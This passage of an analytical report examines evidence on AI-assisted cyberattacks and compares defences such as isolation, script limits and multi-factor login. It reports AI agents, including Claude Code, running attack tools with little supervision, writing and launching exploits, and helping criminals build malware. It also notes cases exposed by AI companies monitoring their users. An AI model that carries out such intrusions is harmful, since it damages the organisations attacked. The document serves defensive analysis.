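Each of these people already had some knowledge or resources for an attack but could not program well, and AI made up for that. AI may therefore change who attacks mainly by letting specialists in email or servers work without a programmer. Kits had already made that possible for common kinds of malware, but they aren't available for every job. The bulk emailer, for example, wanted a platform built around his own ideas, and he often told the AI little more than to do everything itself.

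He also had problems because he didn't understand what he had built with AI. An email authentication check failed every day that the logs cover, and the platform's statistics were often implausible. He noticed many of these problems, but much of the AI's work was repairing faults that its own earlier changes had introduced, whereas a purchased kit has at least been used by other criminals.

The mailing platform suggests that AI could matter more than it did in the $750 example, because the emailer used AI for the part of the operation that is a fixed $400 in that example.

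Talos was careful about another case, a Turkish speaker who hijacked other people's computers, 582 at the operation's peak, to mine cryptocurrency. This person used AI extensively on their servers to repair logins and schedule tasks, but the recovered conversations do not connect AI to the mining tools. A count of "AI-enabled attackers" would include this person, although AI may have had no part in the attack.

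Check Point Research found users of criminal forums arguing over whether to use commercial models, services that criminals sell, or models they could run themselves, and it associates these debates with less skilled users. One of FunkSec's promoters had asked a forum what hackers do with leaked data. These posts are good evidence that beginners want to use AI, but weak evidence that they succeed. Experienced criminals have less reason to ask such questions in public, so beginners are probably overrepresented on forums.

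### How much skill still matters

Anthropic has a larger sample than Talos and reaches a conclusion that seems to contradict Talos's. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which gave them 13,873 observations.

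The most common purpose was developing malware, for which 560 accounts (67%) used Claude. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others in the same network. The "vibe-hacking" HP describes, in which AI helps prepare code before an attack, was therefore far more common among these users than using AI inside a victim's network.

The 67% comes from a sample of Claude users, all of whom used AI by definition, so it does not show that AI writes two thirds of malware. Estimating how many malicious scripts come from AI would require a sample of scripts.

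Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together the threat the person posed, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Over the same time, use of Claude to develop tools fell by 12% and its use to find accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9%, as users started to ask for help during attacks as well as before them.

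Guru and colleagues acknowledge that part of the rise may come from better detection. They chose accounts with enough recorded detail to analyse, and the sample doesn't cover people who used other companies' models. The score also doesn't measure success, so someone who made working malware but never used it could still score highly.

They write that the number of attackers using AI is also growing, but these figures cannot show that. The share with higher scores could have risen even if Anthropic had banned half as many people in the second six months.

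The apparent conflict with Talos is over skill. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between a user's technical sophistication and the rest of the risk score, which means that differences in sophistication accounted for about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score.

Talos judged what people built and how well it worked, whereas Anthropic's score includes a person's intentions and the harm they might have caused. A beginner who asks for ransomware to use on a hospital could therefore score highly even if the program barely runs. The correlation may also have been weakened by the selection of accounts, because people with too little activity to analyse received no score, and many of them may have been the least skilled.

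Together, the studies suggest that less skilled people now attempt more serious attacks, but not that they succeed as often as experts. Neither study tracked beginners to measure how many eventually broke into a system.

### More capable experts

The evidence about skilled attackers is more dramatic but comes from fewer cases. Talos describes Hephaestus, an attack framework with more than a dozen specialised AI agents and 15 written procedures. It could go from researching a victim to establishing lasting access without human intervention, and its operators broke into several organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia. VoidLink, the Linux framework that one developer apparently built with AI in under a week, is similar evidence, but about building attack tools rather than using them.

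In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The exploit let an attacker with a valid password get past the second login check on a popular administration tool. Criminals planned to use it on many victims, and Google thinks its intervention may have stopped them.

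Google's evidence resembles HP's. The exploit had many explanatory notes and a neat, textbook layout, but a person could have produced both. It also included an invented severity rating presented as official. Language models often make up plausible details, and people rarely make up such a rating by accident, so Google had better grounds for its confidence than comments alone would give.

AI agents have also taken part in live attacks. Anthropic reported two prominent cases in 2025. The August case was the extortion operation, which targeted at least 17 organisations. The November case was an espionage campaign that Check Point Research links to China. According to Guru and colleagues, Claude Code ran ordinary security-testing tools by itself and compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

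That campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, although several low-risk accounts used more than its 30 techniques. It stood out because the attackers had Claude connect the techniques and decide what to do next. Check Point Research notes that outside researchers disputed Anthropic's account because the company published no technical traces they could check.

In a later, better-documented case, one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026 with the help of Claude Code and an OpenAI model. Researchers recovered material from the attacker's servers, including 1,088 prompts that led the AI to run 5,317 commands. The AI ran about five commands per prompt, which spared the attacker most of the typing, but the attacker still gave instructions throughout.

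Check Point Research thinks AI has changed the speed and scale of such attacks and given one person the reach of an advanced team, though it does not regard the methods as new.

By the autumn, at least one system needed even less supervision. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, describes a set of AI agents that Google found on an exposed server. The agents studied security updates to popular web applications, worked out which flaws the updates fixed, then wrote and launched attacks with no person involved. Google said attackers still broke in the same way, through stolen passwords and unpatched systems. It also warned of a flood of AI-written exploits that do not work.

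Nobody knows how many similar operations there are. Every case in Check Point Research's digest came to light because the attacker made a mistake or an AI company was monitoring its users, and none because a victim's defences identified it. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and careless attackers are probably overrepresented among them.

They also have little to do with an employee opening a fake invoice. Even if AI has made some experts far more capable, that does not mean experts ran the three campaigns in HP's report, or that AI made those campaigns more dangerous.

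### Has the number of attacks risen?

The clearest official report of an increase came on 24 November 2026, almost a year after HP's data, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers had hit organisations in several sectors using agentic frameworks, programs in which AI agents look for weaknesses and exploit them. The makers of these frameworks mostly intended them for authorised security testing.

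The NCSC's account supports the claim about speed more than the one about capability. The NCSC said the frameworks search exhaustively, learn from failures and cost little to run, but the weaknesses they exploit are not new and the tools give a typical attacker no new abilities. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the NCSC's annual review, similarly assesses that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

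Unlike the security companies, the NCSC has no product to sell, and victims report incidents to it directly. But it wants organisations to take security more seriously, and Martin's article includes no figure for the rise.

More AI-assisted attacks would not necessarily mean more attacks overall. Suppose a country suffers 100 attacks a month and attackers use AI in 10 of them. If they start using it in 40, the total is still 100. The frameworks are also "noisy", meaning they leave obvious traces, so investigators may recognise them more readily than earlier uses of AI.

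Three weeks before the NCSC reported the rise, its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. This observation and the NCSC's later announcement could both be true if attackers had partly switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway, or if exploitation had grown more slowly than the discovery of flaws.

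Other counts have risen. Recorded Future identified 215 flaws that attackers were exploiting in the first half of 2026, up 34% from 161 a year earlier. According to Markovic, Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. These are counts of flaws and exploits rather than attacks, and attackers might use one flaw against a single company or thousands. The counts make a rise in attacks more plausible, but they don't show how large any rise was or how much of it AI caused.

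All of this has little bearing on what HP saw, because HP's data end in December 2025, eight months before the start of the rise that the NCSC reported. Artex, the best-known framework, also came into use later, and the FBI has traced attacks with it back to August 2026.

The attacks also differed in kind. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the NCSC's incidents involved automated attempts to break into services that organisations expose to the internet. The victims in HP's report opened attachments or downloaded files. Using an agent to break into a web server and sending fake invoices are separate methods, and neither requires the other.

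The HP figures that attracted attention can't show whether attacks became more frequent, because they are percentages. If attackers had sent twice as much of every kind of malware in late 2025, email would still have carried 58% of threats, and at least 14% of email threats would still have passed a gateway. HP could publish the number of threats it caught per 1,000 protected PCs each quarter, which would show whether its customers were facing more of them. To link an increase to AI, HP would then have to rule out the simpler possibility that more criminals were buying the same kits.

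## Which defence the findings support

HP's findings support defences that don't depend on recognising malware. One is isolation, which would probably have protected a victim of the fake invoice campaign. Some cheaper measures would probably have worked too, such as stopping office PCs from running downloaded scripts. Almost all of these defences work equally well whether or not AI wrote the script.

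### How isolation works

When an employee opens an email attachment or follows a link, Sure Click creates a small virtual machine for that one task. The document or web page appears in an ordinary window, but the program displaying it runs inside the virtual machine. Features of the PC's processor keep the virtual machine's memory separate from the rest of Windows. HP says the technology works with Intel and AMD processors, and on other makers' PCs.

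If the file contains an infection script, the script can run, download its payload and start it. The payload may then search for saved passwords, but only within the virtual machine, which does not hold the employee's own files. When the employee closes the document, Sure Click discards the virtual machine and any malware in it, as HP (2023) explains in a product brief.

Before that, the software records what the malware did, and HP's threat reports draw on these records. Some malware tries to avoid being observed. HP Wolf Security describes ransomware that checked the programs running on a PC against a list of names to detect a virtual or analysis environment. If such malware shuts itself down, the PC is safe but HP learns less about the attack.

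Sure Click decides where to open a file mainly by where the file came from, so its protection doesn't depend on recognising malware. An attachment from outside the company opens in a virtual machine whether it is a real invoice or new malware. The malware would need to exploit a flaw in the virtual machine's isolation to reach the PC, which ordinary password stealers are not built to do.

Programs are harder to isolate than documents. An employee can read an invoice inside a virtual machine and then close it, but a program they need for work usually has to run on the PC itself. Hirschberger's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in HP Wolf Security Controller*, which describes tests by the security consultancy SEC Consult, says that HP's software scanned downloaded files before letting users release them from isolation. Protection at that point depends on recognising malware.

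Ian Pratt, who makes HP's public case for isolation, helped invent the technology. According to HP's *Reducing Enterprise Cyber Complexity* (2021), he co-founded Bromium, which developed it before HP bought the company. He therefore knows it well, but also has more reason than most HP executives to believe in it.

### Sixty billion clicks and no reported breaches

HP's March 2026 press release, reproduced in Pipeline's *HP Releases Threat Insights Report*, says customers have clicked on over 60 billion attachments, web pages and downloads "with no reported breaches". An earlier HP product page made the same claim about 5 billion.

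A breach counts as reported only if a customer notices it, traces it to something Sure Click had isolated, and tells HP. An infostealer can finish its work in minutes, and a company that later finds its passwords for sale may never learn how they were stolen. HP's June 2026 wording is also narrower, covering only breaches "resulting from those isolated activities", so it would still be accurate if a customer lost data through a file opened outside the virtual machine.

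The figure of 60 billion clicks is HP's own estimate, based on customers' reports and the number of installations. Most of those clicks must have been on harmless pages and documents, which do not test the protection.

Suppose one click in 100,000 was on something malicious, which would make 600,000 tests. If HP heard about every escape, the absence of any reports would suggest, with 95% confidence, that malware escapes less than about once in 200,000 attempts. If HP heard about one escape in ten, the limit would be about once in 20,000. Either would be a very good result, so the claim is some evidence that ordinary malware rarely escapes. But HP's claim includes neither the number of malicious files nor an estimate of how many escapes go unreported.

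Outside laboratories have tested HP's security software, but their tests don't show how much isolation contributed to the results. The German institute AV-TEST tried 16 security products for companies against nearly 25,000 malware samples in March and April 2026. *16 security solutions for Windows 11 clients in companies* (Selinger, 2026) reports that HP's product scored 5.5 out of 6 for protection. In February it had scored the full 6 in a test that let products use all their layers of protection (AV-TEST, 2026). HP's product includes antivirus software as well as isolation, and HP (2024) presented an earlier perfect score as proof of how good the antivirus was.

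To measure that, testers could switch off the antivirus and send malware in by every route an office uses, including email, web downloads and USB sticks. After each attempt, they would need to examine the PC itself instead of relying on the product's records. They should include malware designed to escape from virtual machines, and publish the number of attempts as well as the failures.

SEC Consult came closer to this in 2022 and 2023, because its testers looked for ways round HP's products. Hirschberger reports that Sure Click watched a fixed list of programs, mostly browsers, and treated only the files they downloaded as untrusted. The testers also found that protection logs could be unreliable if a customer had not set up authentication as HP recommends.

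HP replied that most of the findings concerned configuration or threats outside the product's scope, such as malicious users and local administrators. That limit is reasonable for a product meant to protect employees from outsiders, but it means Sure Click cannot be a company's only defence once an attacker controls a PC. The tests covered versions from 2022 and 2023, so they may not describe the current product.

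### What isolation leaves open

Isolation protects only the programs and file types it covers. HP's *Zero Trust Approach*, a product page, lists Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF attachments and several browsers. The list is evidently incomplete or out of date, since it includes no Windows version after 10 and HP says Sure Click also catches malicious archives and executables. A company considering the product would need a current list.

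How many files isolation covers can matter more than how strong the virtual machine is. In an example with invented figures, 1,000 malicious files reach a company's PCs. Behavioural detection alone stops 95% of them, leaving 50 infections. The company then adds isolation, which covers 800 of the files and lets one escape. Behavioural detection misses ten of the other 200, so there are now 11 infections. Making the virtual machine perfect would prevent one more infection, while extending isolation to half of the uncovered files would prevent about five.

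An employee can also carry an attack out of the virtual machine. In a technique called ClickFix, a web page shows a fake CAPTCHA, copies a command to the visitor's clipboard and tells them to run it. HP Wolf Security says its software stopped one such campaign in early 2026. But if a victim pastes the command into the PC's own copy of Windows, the virtual machine that isolates the browser cannot contain it, and another defence has to stop the attack.

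Containment also doesn't stop password theft. A fake login page inside a virtual machine can't infect the PC, but it can still send the attacker whatever the employee types. HP sells credential protection as a separate feature of its security suite, which suggests it does not expect containment to prevent this.

The hardest case is legitimate software that the user agrees to install. In early 2026, attackers sent PDFs about tax documents that led victims to download an archive containing a script. The script installed LogMeIn, a genuine program that IT departments use to control PCs remotely, and opened a tax document so that nothing seemed wrong. The attackers had set up LogMeIn to connect to their own account. The program had a valid signature and communicated with LogMeIn's usual servers, so it lacked many of the signs that security tools look for.

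HP Wolf Security says Sure Click stopped this threat. That is plausible for the tax campaign, because a script opened in a virtual machine would have given the attackers control of only that machine. Other attackers offered fake desktop versions of phone apps, which are a harder test of Sure Click. The victim wants the app on their PC, and a malware scan might well fail to flag a genuine remote-access program. HP itself recommends adding another of its products, Sure Access, to protect sensitive applications.

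Withholding administrator rights from employees could also have stopped the LogMeIn installation. The script needed those rights, so Windows asked the victim to approve the change. An employee without them could not have approved it alone. Techspective's *Analyzing How Attackers Weaponize Trusted Software*, which strongly favours HP's approach, makes the same point about limits on installing software.

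Techspective also argues that behavioural tools will struggle to spot an attacker using LogMeIn, because IT staff use it every day. This is a good argument at companies that use LogMeIn, although they can check which account controls each copy. A company that doesn't use it can treat any copy as suspicious.

Isolation also costs money and takes work to manage, because someone has to decide which files to trust and help staff whose documents don't work normally. It need not make PCs noticeably slower. HP's product scored 5.5 out of 6 for performance in AV-TEST's February results and 6 in the spring, though those tests did not measure how easily people could work on isolated documents.

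### Why Microsoft withdrew Application Guard

Microsoft used to offer similar protection in Windows, called Application Guard, which opened untrusted websites and Office documents in an isolated container. In late 2023, Microsoft announced that it would stop developing the feature. Wagensonner (2025), a Microsoft employee, writes in the post *Deprecation of Microsoft Defender Application Guard* that the company wanted to "streamline our security offerings" and focus on more advanced protection, but does not say that isolation had failed.

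Microsoft has taken years to withdraw Application Guard. The version of Windows 11 released in October 2024 no longer included it, and Microsoft (2026) scheduled its removal from the Edge browser for late September 2026. The company said this would affect relatively few devices. By then, newer versions of Windows already lacked the feature, so the small number doesn't show that customers had never wanted it. It was also off by default, so companies had to turn it on.

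Microsoft (2025) said Office documents would open in Protected View, which restricts editing and active content, instead of in a container. It advised companies to block risky behaviour in Office files and allow only trusted, signed code to run. Microsoft's *Deprecated features* gives much the same advice. For Edge, however, Microsoft recommended the browser's own security features, together with other isolation products where appropriate.

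Microsoft's decision is therefore weak evidence against isolation. The company may think restrictions and detection are enough for most customers, or it may simply have decided that Application Guard was not worth the cost of maintaining. Wagensonner acknowledges that none of the alternatives fully replaces it. Windows Sandbox, for example, isolates programs only if the user remembers to open them there.

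### Detection and ordinary precautions

Behavioural detection can cover activity that never passes through an isolated file, such as an intruder logging in with a stolen password. It can also detect actions like those of the FunkSec ransomware in Unit 42's study, which switched off Windows' built-in antivirus and deleted Windows' backup copies of files.

Because behavioural detection can come too late, isolation complements it, and HP itself sells antivirus software and isolation together as a "layered approach".

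Official guidance recommends a similar mixture. *Phishing Guidance* (2023), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published with partners including the NSA and the FBI, lists browser isolation among about ten measures against malware. It also advises companies to remove administrator rights from ordinary users, allow only approved programs, and offer those programs through an internal app store. An employee looking for Teams would then not need to search the web for an installer.

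CISA also tells companies to block program files with misleading extensions, such as an .exe file labelled as a .doc. This measure is directly relevant to HP's flat-pack campaigns, and a mail filter can apply it without any information about the malware inside.

Limits on scripts can be just as simple. An administrator can set Windows to open downloaded JavaScript files in a text editor instead of running them, and few office workers would notice. PowerShell is harder to restrict because IT staff need it, but a company can limit it to approved scripts. Microsoft is retiring VBScript, the language of the script in the LogMeIn campaign, but that will not stop attackers who use JavaScript, so companies need rules for scripts in general.

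Script logging makes PowerShell keep a record of the code it runs. This helps investigators see what happened and search other PCs for the same code, but it doesn't block an attack. Microsoft plans to remove PowerShell 2.0, an old version that lacks this kind of logging. In the invoice campaign, the log would have been unusually easy to read because the attackers had left all the comments in the code.

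Multi-factor login, which requires something in addition to a password, limits what an attacker can do with stolen credentials. CISA recommends methods that resist phishing, such as FIDO security keys, which work only with the real website. Codes sent by text message are less safe because a fake page can ask for them. Neither method stops a thief who has copied the cookie from an account that is already logged in. After an infostealer infection, the company also has to end any logged-in sessions and change the passwords.

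Patching probably wouldn't have helped the invoice campaign's victims much, since HP reported no software flaw on their PCs. It matters far more against the automated attacks on internet-facing services that Britain's NCSC warned about. Isolation software also needs patches. Vumetric's *Vulnerabilities > HP > Bromium* lists a flaw in older versions of Bromium that could leak protected memory or make a PC stop working, though it was difficult to exploit.

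### The fake invoice, control by control

| Control | Where it could stop the campaign | What it must recognise | Does AI authorship of the script matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email gateway | When the PDF arrives | A suspicious sender, message or link | No, because the script is not in the email |
| Web filter | When the victim follows the link | That attackers have compromised a reputable site | No |
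| Isolation | When the victim opens the PDF or the downloaded file | That the file came from an untrusted source | No |
| Limits on scripts | When the JavaScript file or PowerShell tries to run | A blocked file type or an unapproved script | No |
| Signature detection | Before a script or payload runs | A known file or code pattern | Yes, if AI makes a version that matches no signature |
| Behavioural detection | After a script or payload starts | Suspicious actions | Not directly, but AI could help attackers test new versions faster |
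| Script logging | It does not stop the campaign by itself | Suspicious commands, by an analyst or another tool | Very little, though comments may help the analyst |
| Multi-factor login | When the attacker tries a stolen password | The account holder's registered key or device | No |
| Patching | Probably nowhere on the victim's PC | Which software needs an update | No |

Signature detection is the only defence that AI authorship clearly affects, and it may still catch the attack. A new script can get past signature detection but then download a copy of Formbook or XWorm that matches an existing signature.

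HP's evidence shows that isolation caught this campaign on at least some PCs. It can't show how many similar attacks isolation missed, because HP's sample contains the threats that Sure Click caught. It also can't show whether a rule against running JavaScript files would have worked as well, because Sure Click deliberately lets scripts run inside the virtual machine.

### What to do without knowing who wrote the code

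Pratt's reasoning for containing risky files also supports blocking scripts that staff never need, and blocking them is usually cheaper than running them in isolation. HP's findings therefore give good reason to rely less on recognising malware, but not to choose isolation over every other measure that reduces that reliance.

Most companies should start by removing unnecessary administrator rights, controlling which programs and scripts can run, and using phishing-resistant login. They also need behavioural detection for attacks that get past these measures, and prompt patching for attacks that exploit software flaws. All of this would be sensible even if people had written every script HP found. If AI does let attackers produce new versions much faster, companies that still depend mainly on signatures have more reason to make these changes quickly.

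Isolation is most useful where a company can't block the risky activity. Accounts staff have to open invoices from unfamiliar suppliers, and recruiters have to read CVs from strangers. Their PCs are a better place to start with isolation than those of staff who rarely receive files from outside.
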